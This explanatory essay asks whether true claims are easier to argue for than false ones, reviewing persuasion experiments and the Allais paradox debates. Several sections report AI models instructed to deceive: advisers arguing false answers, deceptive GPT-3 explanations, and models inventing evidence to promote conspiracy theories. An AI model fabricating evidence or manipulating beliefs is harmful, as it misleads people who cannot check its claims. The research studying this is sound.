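Freeborn and colleagues then examined 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose mind changes can award the successful reply a "delta". The researchers used a language model to label each reply with any of ten strategies it used, and tested how well the labels predicted a delta. Conceding points (a coefficient of +0.86) and showing empathy (+0.39) predicted success, while using logic and evidence (−0.16), challenging assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) predicted failure. In this analysis a strategy's effect also varied with a language model's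 forecast for the debate, so the coefficients are not overall effects.

One poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. An unsuccessful reply began by saying that the poster's reasoning ignored happiness. A successful one agreed that money matters up to a point, then argued that beyond a comfortable income, enjoying one's work matters more.

These results are limited even as predictions. The researchers did not control for a reply's length, its place in the thread or its topic, and people had checked few of the labels. "Logic and evidence" may include replies that merely mentioned evidence. A companion paper by Freeborn and colleagues reports that the language model's forecasts, even after adjustment, were slightly worse than the reference forecast used to score them. Improving on those forecasts is therefore not a demanding test of the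 labels.

Predicting deltas more accurately would still not show that the posters had been wrong, because a delta records only that a poster acknowledged a change of mind. Nobody compared the opinions before and after with a correct answer. Someone arguing for a false conclusion can concede a point as graciously as someone arguing for a true one. If concessions make people more likely to abandon their opinions, and equally so whether those opinions are right or wrong, they will produce more deltas, but a delta will be no better evidence that the poster had been wrong. A listener who notices that an opponent's tact has made an argument more appealing has some higher-order evidence, and should consider whether the argument would have seemed as strong without the tact.

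## Whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, a change of mind is some evidence of an earlier error. Otherwise, the likelihood ratio for equally skilled advocates is 1, and the change is no evidence of error. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, rank this question among the most crucial about persuasion by language models. If the truth has a strong advantage, deceptive models may do little damage, but Jones and Bergen warn that if it has none, better models could produce persuasive arguments for arbitrary positions.

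One proposed test for subjects on which nobody can verify the truth is whether a model can persuade people both for and against the same claim. Success in both directions would not rule out that true claims are easier to argue for, since the model might still succeed more often on one side.

### Answers that one person can demonstrate

The advantage of arguing for a true answer is clearest in puzzles like this one. Ann is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Carla. Ann is married and Carla is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Ben is married, he is looking at Carla, who isn't, and if he is unmarried, Ann is looking at him. Many people answer that there is no way to know, because the puzzle doesn't give Ben's marital status. Anyone who sees why the answer is yes can explain it in a sentence, and nobody can make an equally good case that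 there is no way to know.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that on some problems of this kind, a group will usually adopt the right answer if one member proposes it, a pattern known as "truth wins". In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier gave people arguments against the answers they had chosen. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but hardly anyone who had been right switched. When people discussed such problems in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if somebody else was more confident. Many group members could then solve a new problem of the same kind alone, so they had probably understood the argument and not just deferred to the person who made it.

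Laughlin called such problems demonstrable and gave four conditions for them. The group must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem with it. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise a right solution. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

Many questions that raters face fail at least one of these conditions. People comparing two poems may not share a system for ranking them. Someone who doesn't know that a library has changed its hours lacks the information, and someone reading an advanced proof may be unable to tell whether it works. Even in the university classes that Tullis and Goldstone studied, where students were learning the same material, those who disagreed with a partner gave up wrong answers only twice as often as right ones.

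A demonstrable answer can also be hard for an AI system to argue against. One question from Jones and colleagues was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the researchers assigned GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model conceded.

### Thirty questions that people often get wrong

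Most of the questions in Jones and colleagues' four experiments were harder to settle by discussion. Half were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. The researchers chose questions on which people had low accuracy and low confidence. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the main experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

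The experiments varied whether the adviser's current answer was true and whether its earlier answers had been. In the first two, the AI adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the four conversations before the last one. In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 95% of participants whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, participants got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

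These last conversations were about questions on which participants felt unsure. In Experiment 3, with 420 students, the last conversation was instead about the correct answer that each student was most confident in, and every adviser argued for the false answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. Average confidence moved towards the false answer by 61 points in the first group and 24 in the second, on a 100-point scale. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had always been right and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

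The 67% and 21% figures compare advisers' reputations, not the success rates of true and false advice. People who learn the correct answers can work out which adviser to trust, but a good record then makes that adviser's next error more persuasive. Without feedback, seeing four bad arguments in a row did not protect students against a fifth.

To isolate the effect of truth, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the truth of the adviser's claim was independent of the adviser's record. The adviser always opposed the participant's first answer, so an adviser arguing for the truth was talking to someone who had been wrong. The table shows how often participants gave up their first answers. The rows for particular confidence levels come from a statistical model the researchers fitted to the 677 conversations with AI advisers.

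| Adviser and participant | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, all participants | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| AI adviser, participant 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| AI adviser, participant 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |
| AI adviser, last conversation of Experiment 4 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human adviser, last conversation of Experiment 4 | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

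The truth advantage appeared only among participants who were already confident, and nearly all of it came from those who were right and kept their answers. Those who were confident but wrong gave up their answers almost as readily as participants who were unsure. This suggests that some of the confident and correct participants knew something that helped them resist, even though confidence was generally a poor sign of being right.

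A ratio of 1.3 is still low. Since 55% of very confident answers were right, an adviser that always disagreed would need a ratio of about 1.2 to raise accuracy among these participants. On ordinary questions, where confident people are usually right, it would need a much higher ratio.

The advantage also seems to depend on discussion. In Experiment 3, some students received only a one-line hint stating an answer without reasons. Among students who got no feedback, AI advisers in the first four conversations persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with them when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones. Hints persuaded 25% when true and 32% when false. So the true answers were not simply more plausible at first sight. The adviser arguing for false answers in these conversations had also been wrong before, but without feedback its record made no clear difference elsewhere in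 the experiment.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, whom the researchers also assigned to argue for true or false answers. The advantage of true answers over false ones was larger for human advisers than for GPT-5, but this may have less to do with truth than with people being bad at arguing for things they think are false. When human advisers argued against their own original answer, they persuaded 74% of people if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, which is not a clear difference.

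A similar doubt applies to AI advisers, because the true answer was usually the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. Models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where they defended the truth. Without the concessions, the overall advantage for AI advisers shrank and was no longer quite statistically significant, though the link with confidence remained. If a model's neutral answer were false, the same mechanism might work against the truth.

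### Starting points and room to move

Other experiments appear to give more extreme answers, in both directions, but their results depend heavily on what people believed beforehand.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Their 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of true news headlines by 0.40 points more than honest ones did, and ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more.

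This comparison measured the size of the change in belief, regardless of direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations could therefore cause larger changes without being any more convincing. Danry and colleagues' comparison of explanations with verdicts alone avoids this problem. A false verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. For false headlines, the false verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and the explanation added 0.32. The explanations made false verdicts more persuasive, as one would expect if people respond to arguments they cannot check.

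The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation was valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and invalid if it only seemed to support the verdict. When the AI system wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one (a coefficient of −0.35). Danry and colleagues conclude that training people to spot bad logic could protect them. But the result did not extend to true headlines that the system wrongly called false. Discounting invalid explanations there would have made people believe the headlines more, but the estimate (−0.31) was in the opposite direction and could be due to chance. Valid arguments can also have false premises, so people who reject only invalid ones can still be misled.

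People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that true claims are much easier to argue for than false ones. People took a ten-question quiz, with two options per question, while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who promoted an assigned answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 89% of the time with Claude and 85%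 with a human when it was right, compared with 46% and 35% when it was wrong.

But people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time. Much of the apparent success of truthful persuaders therefore came from people who would have been right anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure:

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
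|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Assuming that no one moved away from the answer a persuader argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of people who would have been wrong and misled 22% of those who would have been right, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio for humans was 2.4. With 70% of people starting out right, a human persuader who argued for the right answer half the time would have left accuracy unchanged, and Claude, with its lower ratio, would have reduced it slightly.

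These ratios are rough. The 89% and the 82.4% should be equal, because someone who follows a truthful persuader must give the right answer. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Using the higher figure would raise the ratio to about 2.7 for Claude and 6 for humans. Humans had the larger truth advantage by either measure, as they did in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4.

Claude also misled people less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers hardly changed. Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers learned to discount its arguments after catching it in an error. Those who had confidently resisted one of Claude's false arguments followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% for others. They may have been better informed and would have resisted anyway, but people paired with human persuaders showed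 no such gap. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, who were not paid for right answers, showed no such learning without feedback.

### Conspiracy theories argued in both directions

Much of the recent optimism about AI persuasion comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change people's belief in conspiracy theories, because the belief satisfies a need for control or certainty. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they used general rebuttals, whereas believers often know a lot about their own theory and each relies on different evidence.

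American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and tried to talk the participant out of the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. In the first study, belief on a 100-point scale fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (1.15 standard deviations), and 27% of participants who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second study, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group (0.79 standard deviations).

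These are the figures as first published. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the data in September 2026, with samples of 748 and 1,346 people, and still report that belief fell by about 20%.

The model's claims seem to have been accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true and none false. But the model only argued against conspiracy theories, so the experiment could not show whether people would abandon correct beliefs just as readily.

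The same three researchers and new colleagues have since tested AI arguments both for and against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against that theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The table shows how far average belief moved on a 100-point scale.

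| Model and instructions | Fall after arguing against | Rise after arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | 25.3 | 16.1 |
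| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When models could invent evidence, true claims had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them and as containing more new information. The researchers suggest that people respond to apparent facts, and that false ones persuade equally well because nobody can check them during the conversation.

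One result from the first experiment did suggest that true claims are easier to argue for. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, though, because average belief started at 55, which left more room to fall than to rise.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely changed its success in arguing against them. In 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the assigned theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still raised belief 64% as much as the version that could invent evidence. Few of its claims were false, and it persuaded people mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as Anna did when she discussed abortion with Bob.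 Requiring each statement to be true therefore makes it harder to argue for a falsehood, but still quite possible.

GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, gave true claims a much larger advantage without any instruction to be accurate. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. The advantage arose because the model mostly didn't argue for false claims, so it doesn't mean that people had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone who knew that a model won't argue for falsehoods could still treat its choice of side as evidence.

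The truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to repeat. In the experiment with these four models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it. With most of the models, average belief had moved about as far in both directions, so participants had probably become cautious about saying in public what they now partly believed. Raters who give their judgments in private have less reason to be cautious.

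### Whether a lasting change is more likely to be a correction

Costello, Pennycook and Rand recontacted the participants in their first study ten days and two months later, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if they had all returned to their original beliefs, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

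The lasting change in participants' views may be a sign that they had understood something. Someone impressed only by a fluent argument might return to their old view once the impression faded, while someone with a good reason could remember it. Participants also had two months to hear objections from friends or look things up.

False beliefs can last just as long, however. The participants had presumably held some of their conspiracy theories for much longer than two months. The Stanford students who explained an invented pattern among firefighters kept believing in it even after the researchers told them the evidence was fictitious. A change can also fade even if it was a correction, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

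The durability of a change in judgment is evidence that the change was a correction only to the extent that corrective changes last more often than misleading ones. Suppose an advocate causes 40 corrective and 40 misleading changes. If 90% of the corrective changes and 60% of the misleading ones last two months, 36 corrective and 24 misleading changes remain, so a change that has lasted has a 60% chance of being corrective. If 90% of both kinds last, the chance stays at 50%.

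None of these studies measured the second rate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected the people they had misled before they left, as research ethics required, and Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured answers only during or straight after the conversations. A researcher could mislead people about something harmless, such as the smoothness of a billiard ball, and follow them for a few weeks before correcting them.

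The immediate corrections provide a different test by showing whether a new belief survives criticism. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a statement that the AI system might have lied to them, then talked to a second AI system that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the experiment with four models, people who had heard the case against a theory also talked to the second system, and their new scepticism survived.

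This looks like a way to separate corrections from misleading changes, but the second system had instructions to rebut only what was false, so it argued for the truth in both cases. An equally skilled critic who was free to invent evidence might have persuaded the sceptics to believe their theories again. Surviving criticism is therefore good evidence that a change was a correction if the critic is known to be accurate, but much weaker evidence if the critic is merely persuasive.

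### Why the experiments disagree

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between Trouche and colleagues' results and the later ones. A short logic puzzle contains everything people need to test the argument. To judge whether a shrunken Earth would be smooth, they also need to know the size of mountains and the tolerances of billiard balls. When AI advisers argued for the right answer to this question, they repeatedly gave the scaled height of Mount Everest as about 0.15 millimetres; the correct figure is about 0.04. Few participants could have caught this error in a five-minute conversation.

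Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both prohibited outside sources, so participants couldn't use a search engine to catch errors they could otherwise have caught. Their results apply to people who have to judge an argument by how it sounds and what they already know, such as raters with a strict time limit, but not to a user who can look things up. Debate replaces some of this checking with an opponent who has a reason to point out mistakes.

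Prior confidence helps explain why Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no consistent advantage for true claims when models could invent evidence. They accepted only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale, to avoid comparing committed believers with committed sceptics. Jones and colleagues ended their first two experiments with the questions participants were least sure about, and also found no advantage in those conversations. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study were right 70% of the time without help, so more of them had knowledge to defend. Confidence without knowledge is less useful for resisting persuasion. Believers in the 2024 study, for example, became less confident after eight minutes.

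The advocate's freedom to invent evidence had the clearest effect, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested it with the same model and similar participants. But they ran the experiments with different instructions separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the instructions. The advocate's skill may also matter. Humans had a larger truth advantage than AI models in both studies that compared them, and if this is because the models argue better, the advantage could shrink further as models improve. But the human advisers also knew less and seemed to find it harder to defend what they did not believe, so neither study isolates the effect of skill.

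Access to outside sources is the factor these experiments leave most open, and it would be simple to test. Researchers could give all participants the same questions and the same AI advocates, and let a random half look things up before answering again. If searching mainly helped people keep right answers, the likelihood ratio would rise even though the arguments were the same.

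## When people revise a choice that has no correct answer to check

A choice between a safe gamble and a risky one, or between two poems, has no correct answer. Researchers therefore can't sort later changes of mind into corrective and misleading ones, so they can't calculate a likelihood ratio for them. People still sometimes decide that such a choice was a mistake, usually because it broke a standard they accept. Economists have studied these second thoughts for decades, mostly with a pair of choices in which Leonard Savage broke a rule of his own theory.

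### Savage's lunch with Allais

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, Savage presented a theory of how a rational person decides when the outcome is uncertain. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices, which Savage later restated in dollars:

- In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with a probability of 10%, $500,000 with a probability of 89%, and nothing with a probability of 1%.
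- In the second choice, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with a probability of 11% and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing.

Savage picked Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. Gamble 2 pays $695,000 on average, but he thought the chance of a very large fortune did not make up for even a small risk of winning nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offered nearly the same chance of winning, so he chose the one with the bigger prize.

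Each choice looks sensible by itself. Together they conflict with expected utility theory, which Savage was defending. In this theory, a person assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the gamble with the highest total. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $2,500,000 be 1, and that of $500,000 be *u*. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

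*u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, which means *u* > 10/11

Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have

0.10 > 0.11*u*, which means *u* < 10/11

No value of *u* satisfies both. This conflict is the Allais paradox.

To find out which part of his theory he had broken, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would produce exactly these gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
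| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Gambles 1 and 3 pay the same on the first eleven tickets, as do Gambles 2 and 4. The other 89 tickets pay $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever gamble the person takes.

Savage's sure-thing principle implies that these 89 tickets should make no difference. Suppose a person would prefer one option if they knew an event would happen, and would be indifferent if they knew it wouldn't. Under the principle, they should prefer that option even without knowing whether the event will happen, as long as it is possible. Savage gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat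 would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win.

Savage applied this to his own choices. If the draw produced one of tickets 12 to 100, it would not matter which gamble he had picked, so he considered only the first eleven. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the gift, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but now also preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing that preference, "I have corrected an error."

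He knew this was an odd thing to say, because in an important sense a preference can't be in error. To explain, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial to the man until he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. He then realises that he has made an error.

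### Why Gamble 4 was the error

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) examines what Savage's reasoning achieved. It starts from a problem that the philosopher John Broome raised. Someone can believe that rationality requires consistent preferences but have no way to reason themselves into consistency, because the belief does not give them a next step in their reasoning.

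Savage avoids this problem by reasoning about the gambles themselves, not from the claim that rationality requires his principle. If the draw produces one of the first eleven tickets, he would rather have Gamble 3. If it doesn't, he has no preference between the two gambles. Since one of the eleven might come up, he prefers Gamble 3 overall. Each step seems right to him, and another person could take the same steps.

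These steps give Savage a new preference for Gamble 3 but don't remove his old preference for Gamble 4. On Broome's account, reasoning can only add attitudes. Savage wrote elsewhere that when he sees conflicting preferences side by side, he finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the old preference faded automatically and that Savage merely noticed it had gone.

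It is harder to explain why Savage's preference for Gamble 4 faded and his new preference did not. At lunch he had known every prize and probability, and he had not miscalculated or given in to temptation. Reasoning his way to the new preference did not make it better founded, because one of his premises was his liking for the $500,000 gift, which was as much a gut reaction as his original choice.

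Savage had changed how he looked at the gambles. Allais's description makes it natural to compare a 90% chance of getting nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like a small difference. The table of tickets draws attention to ticket 1, which pays $500,000 or nothing, depending on the gamble. Similarly, $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car and large by itself. Savage never explained why one of these comparisons was correct and the other mistaken. He approved of the ticket table, understandably, since he had built his theory from tables of that kind.

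Someone who did not share this approval could follow every step, notice the contradiction and keep Gamble 4. They might also accept Gamble 3 while looking at the table and go back to Gamble 4 once the table was out of sight. Savage still felt drawn to his original choices. Dietrich and colleagues therefore deny that his reversal supports a common argument for "nudging". According to that argument, officials can identify people's errors by those people's own standards and steer them towards the choices they would have made without the errors.

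The sure-thing principle also lets people resolve the conflict in the other direction. Someone who would swap the gift for ten chances in eleven of a larger fortune can obey the principle by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. A defender of Allais can reject the principle. Tickets 12 to 100 make the $500,000 in Gamble 1 certain, and a person may value certainty for its own sake.

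### Letting people judge their own choices

If theorists can't agree on whether Savage's first choices were wrong, they could let each person judge their own choices. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, recommends calling behaviour rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it that contains no new facts. A gambler was therefore irrational if a theoretical argument makes them regret a bet, but may still have been rational if they regret it because it lost. By this test, choosing Gambles 1 and 4 was irrational for Savage but may be rational for somebody else.

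When experiments show that people break a theory's rules, the test helps theorists decide whether to change the theory to fit people's choices or teach people the theory. If people regret their choices once they understand the theory, teaching will help them by their own standards. If they have no regrets, they will probably go on choosing as before, and the theory has failed even as advice. On this view, surveys and experiments determine whether an axiom is a requirement of rationality, and the answer may vary with education, profession or culture.

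Gilboa points out an awkward consequence of this test. Suppose a decision theorist explains the theory to two people, A and B, who have both made Allais's choices. A understands and wants to change, while B understands nothing. By this test, A has behaved irrationally and B rationally. A stubborn person who follows the explanation perfectly but never admits a mistake also counts as rational.

Gilboa accepts this because the word "rational" is meant to help theorists and decision makers talk to each other, not to reward intelligence. That defence is reasonable for predicting which habits will persist after education, but it works less well for finding out whether someone was wrong, because B never formed an opinion about the principle.

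People who give in too easily cause the opposite problem. Suppose someone chooses Gambles 1 and 3, as Savage eventually did, then hears a good speech on the value of certainty and switches from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. By the test, this person was irrational to obey the sure-thing principle. A suggestible person might abandon either pattern after hearing the case against it, which would make both patterns irrational for them. The result therefore depends on who presents the analysis and which analysis they choose. With factual questions, researchers can address this by arguing against both right and wrong answers and comparing the results. With the gambles, they can still argue in both directions, but they cannot tell which argument misled people.

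Gilboa and several co-authors later refined the definition. They call a decision objectively rational if its defenders could persuade every reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if no argument would persuade the decision maker that it is wrong. The second condition is demanding because it covers every argument, not only the one a particular theorist presented, so a very suggestible person might have no subjectively rational choice.

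### What people do when they see the conflict

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's choices to 29 people, and 59% picked the same pattern as Savage. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional "Dr S". The others, who had obeyed the principle, read an argument for Allais's pattern by "Dr A". Everyone could then choose again. According to Dietrich and colleagues, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

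The choices were hypothetical and the sample was tiny, but even a much larger experiment with the same result would probably not have changed Savage's mind. He regarded his principle as similar to a rule of logic, and people can fail to see why they should follow a rule of logic.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. Before showing any gambles, they asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. The rules included six standard axioms, such as transitivity, which says that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The researchers illustrated each axiom with coloured circles representing unspecified gambles. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and a random draw determined which decision would be paid in real money. About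 85% wanted the standard axioms to choose for them.

The researchers also offered six "control axioms", each of which reverses the conclusion of a standard axiom. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 10% of participants selected these rules, so few people were accepting any rule they were offered.

Participants then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to make people break the axioms. People who had selected an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had selected and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was.

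Two of the six axioms are directly relevant to the Allais paradox. Under branch independence, replacing an outcome that two gambles share with a different shared outcome should not change which gamble a person prefers. Under independence, combining each gamble with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change the preference either. The table shows how participants dealt with these conflicts in the laboratory and in a shorter online experiment with 500 people. In the remaining cases, they changed both the choice and the rule, or changed a choice but left it inconsistent.

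| Rule that the choice broke | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence only | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence only | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six reversed axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

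Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% in the first row as mistakes that people recognised and corrected. When participants resolved a conflict in favour of one side, they sided with a standard axiom 79% of the time and with a reversed one only 36% of the time.

The fourth row shows that when people's choices conflicted with rules the researchers had designed to be unappealing, they changed their choices to fit the rule a fifth of the time. Confusion or a general readiness to follow rules must have caused some of these changes, and may have caused some of those in the first row too. Online participants changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit its opposite, so their changes in favour of independence were not evidence that the axiom itself had convinced them. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention and that independence is one of the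 harder axioms to understand.

The more reflective participants did not tend to side with Savage either. The online participants answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to measure whether people stop to think. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. This is only a correlation, but it isn't what we would expect if careful thought led people to the axiom.

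Leaving a conflict alone may not express a considered view either. Participants left conflicts alone in 31% of their first opportunities to revise and 40% of their last, a difference that could be chance. But in another version of the experiment, where people had more conflicts to work through, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, probably because many of them had grown tired.

Humphrey and Kruse returned to Slovic and Tversky's design in an experiment published in 2024, in which 147 people chose for real money. At first, 60 of them (41%) violated the sure-thing principle. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 (53%) switched to obeying the principle. The 87 who had obeyed it read Allais's argument, and 31 of them (36%) switched to his pattern. Two more switched to the opposite pattern, which corresponds to choosing Gambles 2 and 3. The total number of violations therefore hardly changed,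 going from 60 to 61.

The kind of violation did change. Before reading the arguments, people who broke the principle were fairly evenly split between Allais's pattern and its opposite. Afterwards, 50 had Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite. No one had offered an argument for the opposite pattern, choosing Gambles 2 and 3, and it is hard to think of one. Most people who started with that pattern abandoned it when they read Savage's argument.

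This affects how to read the 53%. The published counts imply that Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48% of the people who started with Allais's pattern. Allais's argument persuaded 36% of those who had followed Savage. So when both patterns were defended, the two arguments were about equally persuasive. By Gilboa's test, the original choice was irrational for a large minority of each group.

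Some people would presumably have switched anyway, and the experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything. But random switching probably doesn't explain most of the moves to Allais's pattern, since 31 people made that move and only two moved to the pattern that nobody had defended.

### Intentional violations and ones that people take back

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in ways that made it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the reversed axioms, which could have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also showed the gambles side by side, so participants could see when choosing one would mean missing out on the other's prize.

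Regret can then be a reason to break even a very basic rule. In one choice, both gambles had a 20% chance of paying €30. The first had a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, and both otherwise paid nothing. The first gamble is better by first-order stochastic dominance, since it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. But a single draw settled both gambles, and 20% of the time the first would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome might knowingly take the second.

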